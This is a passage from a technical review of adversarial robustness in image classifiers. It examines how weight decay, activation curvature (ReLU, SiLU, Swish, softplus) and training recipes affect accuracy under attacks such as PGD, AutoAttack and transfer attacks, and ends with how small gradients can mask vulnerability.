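*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) has a cleaner test of weight decay in standard training. The experiment used small ReLU networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units, to separate handwritten 8s from 9s. Networks trained with no weight decay and with λ = 0.01 had similar accuracy on clean images. Over ten repetitions, the network with decay had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under an ℓ2 attack with full access to the network. The difference in errors was statistically significant, and smaller logits alone cannot explain it.

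The same pattern appeared in a malware detector, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an Android application to disguise it. The pattern also held for support vector machines and logistic regression, but only among models of the same type. The logistic classifier with the weaker penalty had the largest input gradients of any model, yet it was not the most vulnerable.

Attackers often lack access to the network they want to fool. In a transfer attack, they train a substitute network, called a surrogate, and hope that perturbations that fool the surrogate also fool the target. Let ∇ℓ be the target's loss gradient and φ its angle to the surrogate's. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation against a nearly linear surrogate has length ε and follows the surrogate's gradient. It raises the target's loss by about

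ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos φ.

When the attacker has full access to the target, φ is zero and the increase in loss is ε‖∇ℓ‖₂. Weight decay can therefore weaken a transfer attack by reducing the target's gradient, but it can also strengthen the attack by making that gradient more like those of other networks, which reduces φ. In the experiments on digits, models with stronger regularisation made better surrogates, because their loss surfaces changed less from one training sample to another.

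### A wide sweep of λ in standard training

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured both kinds of vulnerability on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks without adversarial examples at 18 values of λ. They then attacked the networks with Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per image, and with perturbations transferred from ten surrogates. The surrogates had various architectures and were trained with the default settings, including λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy for some of the single networks, averaged over three runs.

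| λ | Clean | Query attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 88% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 87% | 26% | 41% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 88% | 25% | 18% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 94% | 32% | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 28% | 0% |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 93% | 33% | 0% |
| 10⁻² | 79% | 16% | 11% |

Zimmer and Karame's results for single networks do not support their conclusion that more weight decay helps against query attacks. Accuracy under the query attack stayed between 23% and 34% up to λ = 4 × 10⁻³, then roughly halved. They ran one sweep for each of four training settings. The default configuration appears in all four sweeps, and its accuracy under this attack ranged from 26% to 34%, so most of the variation with λ could be chance.

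The effect is clearer in ensembles of five networks, each trained on a separate fifth of the data. As λ rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, accuracy under the query attack rose from 31% to 47%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77% to 91%, which accounts for part of the gain under attack.

None of these networks is robust in the usual sense. Square Attack with 500 queries is a weak test, and the normally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in the previous section had 0% accuracy under PGD-20 at the same perturbation budget.

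Under transfer attacks, networks with little weight decay did much better than those with the default λ. This appears to contradict the results on digits, but both are consistent with the formula above. The surrogates used the default λ, so a target with the same setting probably had similar gradients. Zimmer and Karame measured gradient similarity directly for the learning rate, and found that lowering the target's rate reduced the median cosine between its gradient and a default surrogate's from about 0.25 to nearly 0.

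This protection may vanish if the attacker also trains surrogates with little decay, which Zimmer and Karame did not test. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because accuracy under the transfer attack varied widely even among networks trained with almost no decay. At the three smallest values of λ, decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by at most about 12% over all of training, yet the accuracies were 16%, 27% and 41%.

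Tuning did not close the gap with adversarial training either. Zimmer and Karame searched over λ, learning rate, momentum and batch size together, and selected a single network with 87% clean accuracy, 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. An adversarially trained network scored 86%, 69% and 68% on the same three measures. The evidence on CIFAR-10 therefore contradicts the claim that weight decay can replace adversarial training.

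### Small changes of λ in adversarial training

Pang and colleagues examined the training settings in 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of λ = 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. To see whether this difference matters, they trained two wide residual networks, WRN-34-10 and the twice-as-wide WRN-34-20, with each value and kept the ReLU activations and all other settings fixed. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

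| Network | λ | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 10⁻⁴ | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 10⁻⁴ | 86.2% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.7% | 51.4% | 49.0% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 87.0% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Increasing λ from the smallest of the three values to the largest raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points under PGD-10 and by nearly 6 under AutoAttack, but changed clean accuracy by less than one point. Tuning λ on clean images alone would therefore have given little reason to prefer any of the three values.

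This sensitivity makes many published comparisons between defences hard to interpret. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, originally used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Changing only this value to 5 × 10⁻⁴ raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 4 points, which put it ahead of every method then on the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra training data. Two faster forms of adversarial training, which ran for 15 and 24 epochs, gained 1.1 and 1.4 points from the same change.

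Increasing weight decay can også lower adversarial accuracy. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a sweep of weight decay λ for DS-Net, an architecture that combines several types of block. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 49.7% at λ = 4 × 10⁻⁴, 54.1% at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 49.7% again at 7 × 10⁻⁴. The peak is surprisingly narrow, and the other training settings may have suited the middle value best.

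### L2 penalties and robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and found it on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% at its peak to 48.6% at the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

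Weight decay is a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, so Rice and colleagues tested a range of L2 penalties on an 18-layer residual network. With the best penalty, robust accuracy at the end of training was 44.8%. Stopping early, at the point where accuracy on 1,000 held-out images was highest, gave 53.1%. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting left the network unable to fit the data. (The text gives the best λ as 5 × 10⁻² and a figure caption as 5 × 10⁻³.)

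This result is compatible with the large effect that Pang and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different ranges of λ. Rice and colleagues tested only 5 × 10⁻⁴ and values ten or more times larger, whereas Pang and colleagues compared 5 × 10⁻⁴ with smaller values. Together, the studies suggest that robust accuracy is highest somewhere near 5 × 10⁻⁴ for these networks, and that increasing λ further is no substitute for early stopping.

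Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, searched more finely. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the best fixed value was 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, and even at that value the network overfitted somewhat. Smaller values made the overfitting worse, and larger ones raised the loss on the training data. They then let λ change at every step t:

λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖,

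where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights and c is a constant. This keeps the pull of the decay in a fixed ratio to the pull of the loss. The decay grows stronger when the loss gradient is large and weaker when it is small. The next table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with early stopping in every case.

| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Fixed | Adaptive |
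|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 5 × 10⁻³ | 32.4% | 39.2% |

The best fixed λ varied by a factor of 10,000 between datasets, so a value that works on CIFAR-10 may be far from the best on another dataset. The best λ also depended on the optimiser. On CIFAR-100, with an optimiser designed to reduce weight-space sharpness, raising λ from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻³ increased robust accuracy from 22.6% to 26.4%.

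Adaptive decay also raised clean accuracy on every dataset except Flowers. However, the CIFAR-10 baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% with a fixed λ, compared with 50.0% for adaptive decay here, though they used a slightly deeper network and a different learning-rate schedule. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting for a poor schedule.

### Margins, overfitting and the learning rate

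Pang and colleagues attribute the benefit of weight decay to larger margins. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space around several images, with one axis along a PGD-10 perturbation and the other in a random direction. The region of correct predictions was larger at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ than at 10⁻⁴. The plots cover only a few images, but the main problem is that margins explain little. The network classifies an image correctly under every perturbation within a budget exactly when the image's distance to the decision boundary exceeds that budget. Higher robust accuracy therefore already means that more images have large margins, and the reason weight decay enlarges them still needs explaining.

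A more substantive explanation is that weight decay reduces overfitting. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, networks with small λ learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks have larger weights than normally trained ones, and suggests that small weights cannot fit the perturbed training images. On this account, training increases the weights, and the resulting network fits the training images well but generalises poorly. In those experiments, stronger decay reduced the weight norms and improved generalisation but worsened the fit, and at λ = 10⁻² training failed completely.

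The decline late in training cannot be the whole explanation, though. The table's accuracies for the wide residual networks come from each network's best checkpoint, before most of the decline. Pang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate earlier for the two smaller values of λ, just before overfitting set in. Those networks matched the clean accuracy of the network with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ but were less robust.

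Weight decay also shows little sign of preventing overfitting to the training attack in particular. If it prevented this, it should help at least as much against unfamiliar attacks as against PGD. But in WRN-34-10, the gap between accuracy under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack grew from 3.0 points at λ = 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 points at 5 × 10⁻⁴, and it grew in WRN-34-20 too. Decay seems to help the network generalise to new images more than to new attacks.

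The remaining explanation is that weight decay changes the effective learning rate. With batch normalisation, this rate settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), as derived earlier, so raising λ fivefold would raise it by a factor of about 2.2. If the effective learning rate matters for robustness, changing the nominal learning rate η should have a similar effect to changing λ.

Pang and colleagues also trained WRN-34-10 with larger batches for the same number of epochs, which allows a rough check. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the number of steps to a quarter, so at a fixed η and λ the weights decay a quarter as much per epoch, as they would with λ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ at the original batch size. Accuracy under PGD-10 at batch size 512 was 50.2%, between the 49.5% and 52.1% measured at λ = 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. Raising η fourfold to compensate brought it back to 55.5%, and clean accuracy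 hardly changed.

This agreement suggests that the product of η and λ matters more than λ alone. It does not show whether the cause is the total decay or the size of the effective steps, and larger batches also make the gradient less noisy. The product may also help explain why AdamW did worse than SGD in the same study, with 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 compared with 48.5%. AdamW used a learning rate of 0.0001, one thousandth of SGD's. If λ stayed at its default, decay shrank each weight by only a thousandth as much per step as it did with SGD.

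The adaptive method of Ghiasi and colleagues gives further evidence that the course of training matters. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the overall weight norm from 35.6 to 7.1. If all layers shrank equally, this would raise the effective learning rate about 25-fold at the same η. The adaptive network also reached a lower value of the fixed-λ objective (0.08) than the network trained to minimise that objective (0.58), and the same was true on three of the other five datasets. On those four datasets, training with a fixed λ therefore stopped well short of the objective's minimum, so the penalty alone cannot account for the difference in robustness.

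## Smooth activations in adversarial training

Replacing ReLU with another activation function can change the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by several percentage points, but studies disagree on whether it helps or hurts. SiLU raised robust accuracy by nine points in one study on ImageNet and lowered it by three in another on CIFAR-10. The studies used different training attacks, weight decay and amounts of data, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

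### Two gradients in every training step

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie et al., 2020) argues that ReLU's sharp corner at zero weakens adversarial training. Each training step uses gradients twice, to find the perturbation and to update the weights. A ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −0.01 contributes nothing to either gradient, although a tiny change would switch it on. Softplus with β = 10 has a slope of 0.475 at the same point. Softplus is ReLU averaged over random shifts of its input, so its slope also reflects ReLU's slope at nearby inputs, which helps an attack that takes large steps.

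Xie and colleagues tested this argument without changing the function the network computes. They kept ReLU in the forward pass but replaced its derivative with that of softplus (β = 10) in the backward pass. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with λ = 10⁻⁴ and the attack that needs the least computation, a single gradient step of 4/255. The last column of the table gives accuracy under PGD-200 with the same maximum perturbation.

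| Softplus gradient used for | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smoother gradient strengthened the attack. Using it in a single-step attack lowered the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9%, and of an adversarially trained one from 48.7% to 48.0%. The smoother gradient also improved the weight updates, lowering the final training loss from 2.71 to 2.59.

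More computation made up for only part of the difference. Adding a second attack step to ordinary ReLU training raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Training for twice as many epochs lowered the training loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that longer training can't fix the problems caused by ReLU's gradient. Robust overfitting could also have caused the drop, since Rice and colleagues observed it on ImageNet too.

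### Smooth functions in both passes

Robust accuracy rose further when Xie and colleagues also used smooth functions in the forward pass. It reached 38.7% with softplus (β = 10) and 42.3% with SiLU, compared with 33.0% for ReLU. ResNet-152, a ReLU network with three times as many layers, reached 39.4%. Clean accuracy with SiLU was 69.7%.

Unlike ReLU, SiLU is smooth and also gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To test smoothness without negative outputs, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and x − log(αx + 1)/α for positive ones. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy, so most of the gain does not require negative outputs. Low curvature doesn't seem to be necessary either, because the second derivative of SmoothReLU just above zero is α, which starts at 400 and is adjusted during training.

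Comparing ELU with CELU better isolates the effect of the corner. Both functions equal x for positive inputs and level off at −α for very negative ones. ELU has a corner at zero unless α = 1, whereas CELU, which uses α(exp(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs, is smooth for every α. As α rose from 1 to 2, robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2% with ELU but only to 40.6% with CELU. At α = 2, ELU's slope changes by 1 at zero, as much as ReLU's, and ELU and ReLU gave almost the same robust accuracy.

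The single-step training attack limits how far these results generalise. The ReLU network kept 48.7% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 33.0% under PGD-200, so its training perturbations were far from the worst ones within the budget. A smooth activation may help mainly by making the perturbation found in one step closer to the one found in many. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that training with fewer than seven steps often leads to gradient masking without special care.

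Other results also suggest a smaller effect. In the ImageNet experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues described earlier, adversarially trained ResNet-50s had similar robust accuracy with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. Those networks started from pretrained weights, so the experiments aren't a direct replication.

Xie and colleagues got mixed results on CIFAR-10 when they trained ResNet-18 with a single-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus scored 2.3 points higher than ReLU and GELU scored 0.7 points higher, but SiLU and ELU were clearly worse. Training error was 4.1 points higher with SiLU than with ReLU, and 10.6 points higher with ELU. Better gradients should have lowered this error, so something else about these two functions must have made the perturbed images harder to fit.

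### Less overfitting with a stronger training attack

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a ten-step attack at 8/255 for 200 epochs, with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. The table shows robust accuracy on training images and, under PGD-20, on test images. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 train | Final test | Best test | CIFAR-100 train | Final test | Best test |
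|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 93.6% | 18.6% | 22.5% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 79.9% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 58.0% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 39.7% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 37.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was 33 points for ReLU and 7 for SiLU. Singla and colleagues correctly describe this as a reduction in overfitting, but the gap narrowed because training accuracy fell by 26 points. Test accuracy did not improve at either checkpoint.

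On CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 18.8% to 24.3%. Early stopping gives ReLU the same benefit, however, and the best checkpoints of the two networks differ by only 0.1 points. In practice, SiLU makes it possible here to train to the end with little loss of robustness, without held-out images to choose a checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, the final SiLU network had lower clean accuracy than the final ReLU network, at 80.6% compared with 83.7%.

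LiSHT is smooth but overfitted even more than ReLU, so smoothness alone does not prevent overfitting. Singla and colleagues showed that smoothness is not necessary either. They used leaky ReLU, whose slope is 1 for positive inputs and k for negative ones. At k = 0.5 the function still has a corner at zero, but robust accuracy was 52.7% on the training set and 48.7% on the test set, a gap of only 4 points.

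A likely explanation is that all these low-gap functions are closer to linear. Leaky ReLU can be written as

½(1 + k)x + ½(1 − k)|x|,

which is 0.75x + 0.25|x| at k = 0.5, compared with 0.5x + 0.5|x| for ReLU. Near zero, SiLU is approximately x/2 + x²/4, so its non-linear part is also weak for small inputs. A network built from such units finds the perturbed training images harder to fit, much as it would with stronger weight decay.

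Extra width offset this effect. In wide residual networks, SiLU with a width factor of 4 performed as well as ReLU with a factor of 15. At large widths, ReLU's final test error matched SiLU's, and Singla and colleagues suggest that low-curvature activations may not be useful there.

### A peak at moderate curvature

The activations above differ in overall shape as well as in curvature. In *RCR-AF* (2025), Yu and colleagues separated the two with their three-function family, described earlier. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

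For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the three functions gave different curves when robust accuracy was plotted against each function's own scale parameter. When it was plotted against max|σ″|, the curves nearly coincided up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until max|σ″| reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. The pattern was the same for a wider network, the other training methods and CIFAR-100. The table compares functions under DAJAT, an adversarial training method that relies on data augmentation.

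| Activation | max\|σ″\| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | unbounded | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.6% | 48.8% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Softplus, β = 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Swish, β = 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

The best activation functions are only slightly rounded versions of ReLU. Softplus with β = 28 differs from ReLU by at most 0.025. If the pre-activations have variance 1, only about 5% of them fall where the second derivative exceeds half its maximum. SiLU, by contrast, bends gradually across most of the range.

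Robust accuracy depends on more than maximum curvature. ELU has the highest maximum curvature of the four standard smooth functions in the table but by far the lowest robust accuracy. Its outputs approach −1 for very negative inputs, whereas outputs near zero for such inputs worked best in other experiments with adversarially trained networks, described below.

Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting and chose the best curvature from a sweep. Gowal and colleagues trained the same wide residual network ten times and obtained 50.80 ± 0.23% robust accuracy. If Yu's runs varied by a similar amount, the best of 50 equally good runs would beat the average by only about half a point. Chance therefore cannot plausibly explain a lead of 3.4 points over ReLU, but it makes the limits of 4 and 10 uncertain.

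The proposed mechanism has weaker support. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline at high curvature to weight-space sharpness, and derive a formula for the diagonal of the Hessian with respect to the weights. For a squared loss with output f and target y, the entry for weight θₖ is

(∂f/∂θₖ)² + (f − y) · ∂²f/∂θₖ².

The activation's second derivative appears in the second term of the formula. These entries were smallest when max|σ″| was between 4 and 10. But Yu and colleagues measured them in networks trained without attacks, so the measurements do not show what happened in the robust networks. The formula also does not explain why the entries grew when max|σ″| fell below 4. Networks in that range had lower clean accuracy, and their larger errors may account for the increase.

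### The same peak in an earlier experiment

Singla and colleagues' results for Swish agree with this peak, although they recommend low curvature. They varied only β. The table gives final accuracies on CIFAR-10, with max|σ″| = β/2.

| β | max\|σ″\| | Robust, train | Robust, test | Clean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 73.6% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 80.6% |
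| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 83.6% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.5% | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The highest test robust accuracy, 50.6%, occurred at a curvature of 5 (β = 10), which also had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, 39 points. A small gap is therefore a poor criterion for choosing an activation. The evidence that robust accuracy peaks within the Swish family is limited, because Singla and colleagues tested no β between 10 and the ReLU limit. With early stopping, the advantage of β = 10 over ReLU shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance.

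The training column supports the argument of Xie and colleagues. Swish with β = 10 differs from ReLU by at most 0.028, so networks using either function should be able to fit the data about equally well. Yet with a ten-step attack, the Swish network classified 6.7% more of the perturbed training images correctly than the ReLU network did. Most plausibly, smoothing ReLU's corner at zero made the network easier to train.

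This may explain why the effect of curvature is not monotonic. Rounding ReLU slightly improves the gradients and hardly changes what a unit can compute. Rounding it further improves the gradients little more and makes the units nearly linear, so the network fits both training and test images less well.

### Activations with learned curvature

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, varied one property of the activation at a time and then optimized its shape during training. With fixed shapes, ResNet-18 was most robust on CIFAR-10 when negative inputs gave outputs near zero. Over three runs per setting, Swish did best at a β of about 5, with a robust accuracy above 49%, compared with about 48% for ReLU and 47.5% for SiLU. A β of 5 gives a curvature of 2.5, somewhat below the range that Yu and colleagues found.

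In a second set of experiments, Dai and colleagues trained the shape parameter along with the weights, using one value for the whole network. They also introduced PSSiLU, a version of Swish with a second parameter that controls the slope for negative inputs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with and without six million synthetic images.

| Activation | ResNet-18 | With extra data | WRN-28-10 | With extra data |
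|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 48.5% | 53.7% | 52.0% | 59.3% |
| SiLU | 47.4% | 54.1% | 48.4% | 55.1% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 44.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Swish, learned β | 49.6% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 60.4% |
| Softplus, learned β | 49.3% | 56.8% | 52.7% | 60.9% |
| PSSiLU | 49.3% | 58.2% | 51.5% | 62.0% |

Without extra data, the learned functions were at most 1.2 points better than ReLU, and two of them were slightly worse in the wide network. (The paper's text reports a gain of 2.28 points for PSSiLU in that setting, which contradicts the results table.) With extra data, all three were better in both networks, by 1.1 to 4.5 points. This fits the explanation above, because an activation that helps a network fit the training images should help more on test images when the network has enough data to avoid overfitting.

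The learned βs were about 9 and 11 for Swish and 27 and 40 for softplus, which correspond to curvatures between 4.7 and 9.9. These curvatures all lie within the range of Yu and colleagues, but the βs were learned by lowering the training loss, which need not maximise robustness on new images. For example, when Dai and colleagues made the negative slope of leaky ReLU learnable in ResNet-18, it settled at −0.41, although a slope of zero gave better test robustness. Singla and colleagues likewise found that a slope of −0.2 raised training robust accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered test robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

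### Weight decay acts on the shape of smooth activations

Most of these comparisons used the same λ for every activation, which may favour some functions over others. Pang and colleagues compared eight activations on ResNet-18 and lowered λ from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for ELU, CELU, tanh and one other function, because these four performed much worse at the usual value. Even with the lower λ, they scored between 49.1% and 52.1% under PGD-10, compared with 53.6% for ReLU. Softplus reached 54.3% at the usual λ.

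Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tuned the weight decay coefficient λ separately for ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU, choosing from 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. The best value differed between functions but was generally one of the higher ones. Exempting the learned scales and shifts of batch normalisation from weight decay was crucial for the smooth functions.

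Huang and colleagues report this as an empirical finding, but the rescaling identity suggests an explanation. If batch normalisation multiplies a normalised pre-activation u by a learned scale γ, then

SiLU(γu) = γ · u · sigmoid(γu),

which is γ times Swish with β = γ. Decay that shrinks γ from 1 to 0.5 therefore turns SiLU into a flatter function, and in the experiments of Singla and colleagues, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 48.9% to 45.2%. For ReLU, shrinking γ and the learned shift together only scales the output, which later normalisation can largely cancel.

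The identity also shows that SiLU networks with batch normalisation can compute everything that learned-β Swish networks can. Multiplying all the learned scales and shifts by β, and dividing the last layer's weights by β, converts a Swish network into a SiLU network. Learned Swish's 2.2-point lead over SiLU in ResNet-18 must therefore come from training. Weight decay on the scales would contribute to this lead, because a SiLU network needs scales about ten times as large to match β = 10.

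For the same reason, the range of 4 to 10 for max|σ″| is not universal. The relevant curvature also depends on the learned scales, which depend on λ.

### When ReLU wins and when SiLU wins

Huang and colleagues compared the activation functions across several network sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, repeating each experiment with different random seeds. They tuned λ for each function and exempted the normalisation parameters from weight decay. With a basic recipe of 100 epochs of TRADES, ReLU performed better than the smooth functions in most cases.

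Under a more advanced training recipe on CIFAR-10, however, smooth functions did better than ReLU, particularly SiLU. This recipe trained for 400 epochs with larger batches and used a running average of the weights (weight averaging). Huang and colleagues nevertheless kept ReLU in the network block they recommend.

Gowal and colleagues also found that SiLU performed best on CIFAR-10, although other smooth functions did not necessarily improve on ReLU. Their strongest models were larger networks trained with SiLU and weight averaging. Extra data alone does not explain SiLU's success, since Dai and colleagues found that SiLU remained four points behind ReLU in the wide network even with six million extra images. The training recipe evidently matters, but these studies do not show which part of it favours SiLU.

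### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of activations requires tuning the weight decay coefficient λ for each function and stating whether decay applies to the normalisation parameters. In the ReLU networks of Pang and colleagues, changing λ alone shifted accuracy under PGD-10 by over seven percentage points, which is larger than most differences between activations.

The number of attack steps during training also needs to match the intended use, because smoother gradients may help a one-step attack more than a ten-step one. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that CELU outperformed ReLU when training used PGD with many iterations, whereas Pang and colleagues, using ten steps and a different λ, found CELU worse. The ranking of two functions may therefore depend on the training setup.

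Comparisons should report both the final and the best checkpoint. In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, SiLU leads ReLU by 5.5 points at the final checkpoint but trails by 0.1 at the best one. Comparisons should also use strong test attacks. Gowal and colleagues report that MART, a ReLU-era variant of adversarial training, in one extreme case gave 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.6% under stronger attacks.

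Small differences require repeated runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a half-point lead from one run each is weak evidence of a real difference. For functions with an adjustable β, researchers should also choose β on held-out images and report the learned normalisation scales, since β and the scales together determine how sharply the units bend.

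### Activations in the leading robust models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and other strong attacks. In April 2026, the leading model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a wide residual network with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images. All the paper's models use SiLU and were trained using TRADES with a ten-step attack, weight averaging and weight decay λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

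The second entry adds an extra operation to the first entry's network, and the third is a smaller network by Bartoldson and colleagues, so the top three all use SiLU. The PSSiLU network of Dai and colleagues ranked 26th, with 61.6% robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a 2023 network ranked first with 42.7% robust accuracy. It came from the paper whose training method Bartoldson and colleagues adopted.

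SiLU's curvature of 0.5 is far below the range in which Yu and colleagues found the highest robustness. The leaderboard shows that a network with such a low-curvature activation can still reach the highest known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, given enough data and computation. This does not contradict Yu and colleagues' result, because Bartoldson and colleagues used SiLU throughout and varied the size of the network and the data instead. Training the same network with Swish at a β of about 10 would test whether more curvature still helps at that scale.

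## When flatness and small gradients mislead

A network's slope and curvature at a data point describe its behavior only very close to that point, and sharpness with respect to the weights does not measure sensitivity to the input. A network can therefore look safe by these measures and still misclassify inputs a short distance away.

### A flat spot next to a decision boundary

Take a classifier with one input and the score

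f(x) = 1 − σ(100(x − 0.03)),

which predicts class A when the score is positive. The data point is x = 0. If σ is softplus with β = 3, the score there is almost exactly 1 and its slope is −0.012, so extrapolating along a straight line puts the decision boundary at x ≈ 81. The boundary is actually at x ≈ 0.04. Taking the second derivative (−3.7) into account brings the estimate down to 0.73, which is still 18 times too far, because most of the unit's bend lies between the data point and the boundary. Srinivas and colleagues describe this combination of a small gradient and high curvature as an instance of gradient masking. Their normalised curvature does give a warning here, since it is about 300.

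With ReLU in place of softplus, even that warning disappears. The slope, second derivative and normalised curvature at x = 0 are all exactly zero. A PGD attack that starts at the data point never moves, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. With a budget of 0.05, an attack that starts at a random allowed point finds a nonzero slope only 20% of the time. The local linearity error over this budget is 2, which would reveal the problem, but a PGD search for that error can get stuck in the same flat region.

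In the softplus version, the slope at the data point is tiny but has the right sign. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign, so it reaches the boundary easily. So smooth activations make this kind of masking less likely, although the boundary is in almost the same place.

### Saturated losses and the scale of the logits

The loss gradient also vanishes when the network is very confident, so it depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, let m be the correct logit minus the other one. If we multiply both logits by a positive number a, the loss gradient has norm a·q·‖∇m‖, where q = 1/(1 + exp(am)) is the probability of the wrong class. The table uses m = 2 and ‖∇m‖ = 10.

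| a | Probability of the wrong class | Norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁴ |

All four networks make the same predictions on every input. If m is linear, the boundary is 0.2 away in each. The last gradient is far below the smallest positive number single-precision arithmetic can represent, so the computer stores it as zero and PGD cannot move.

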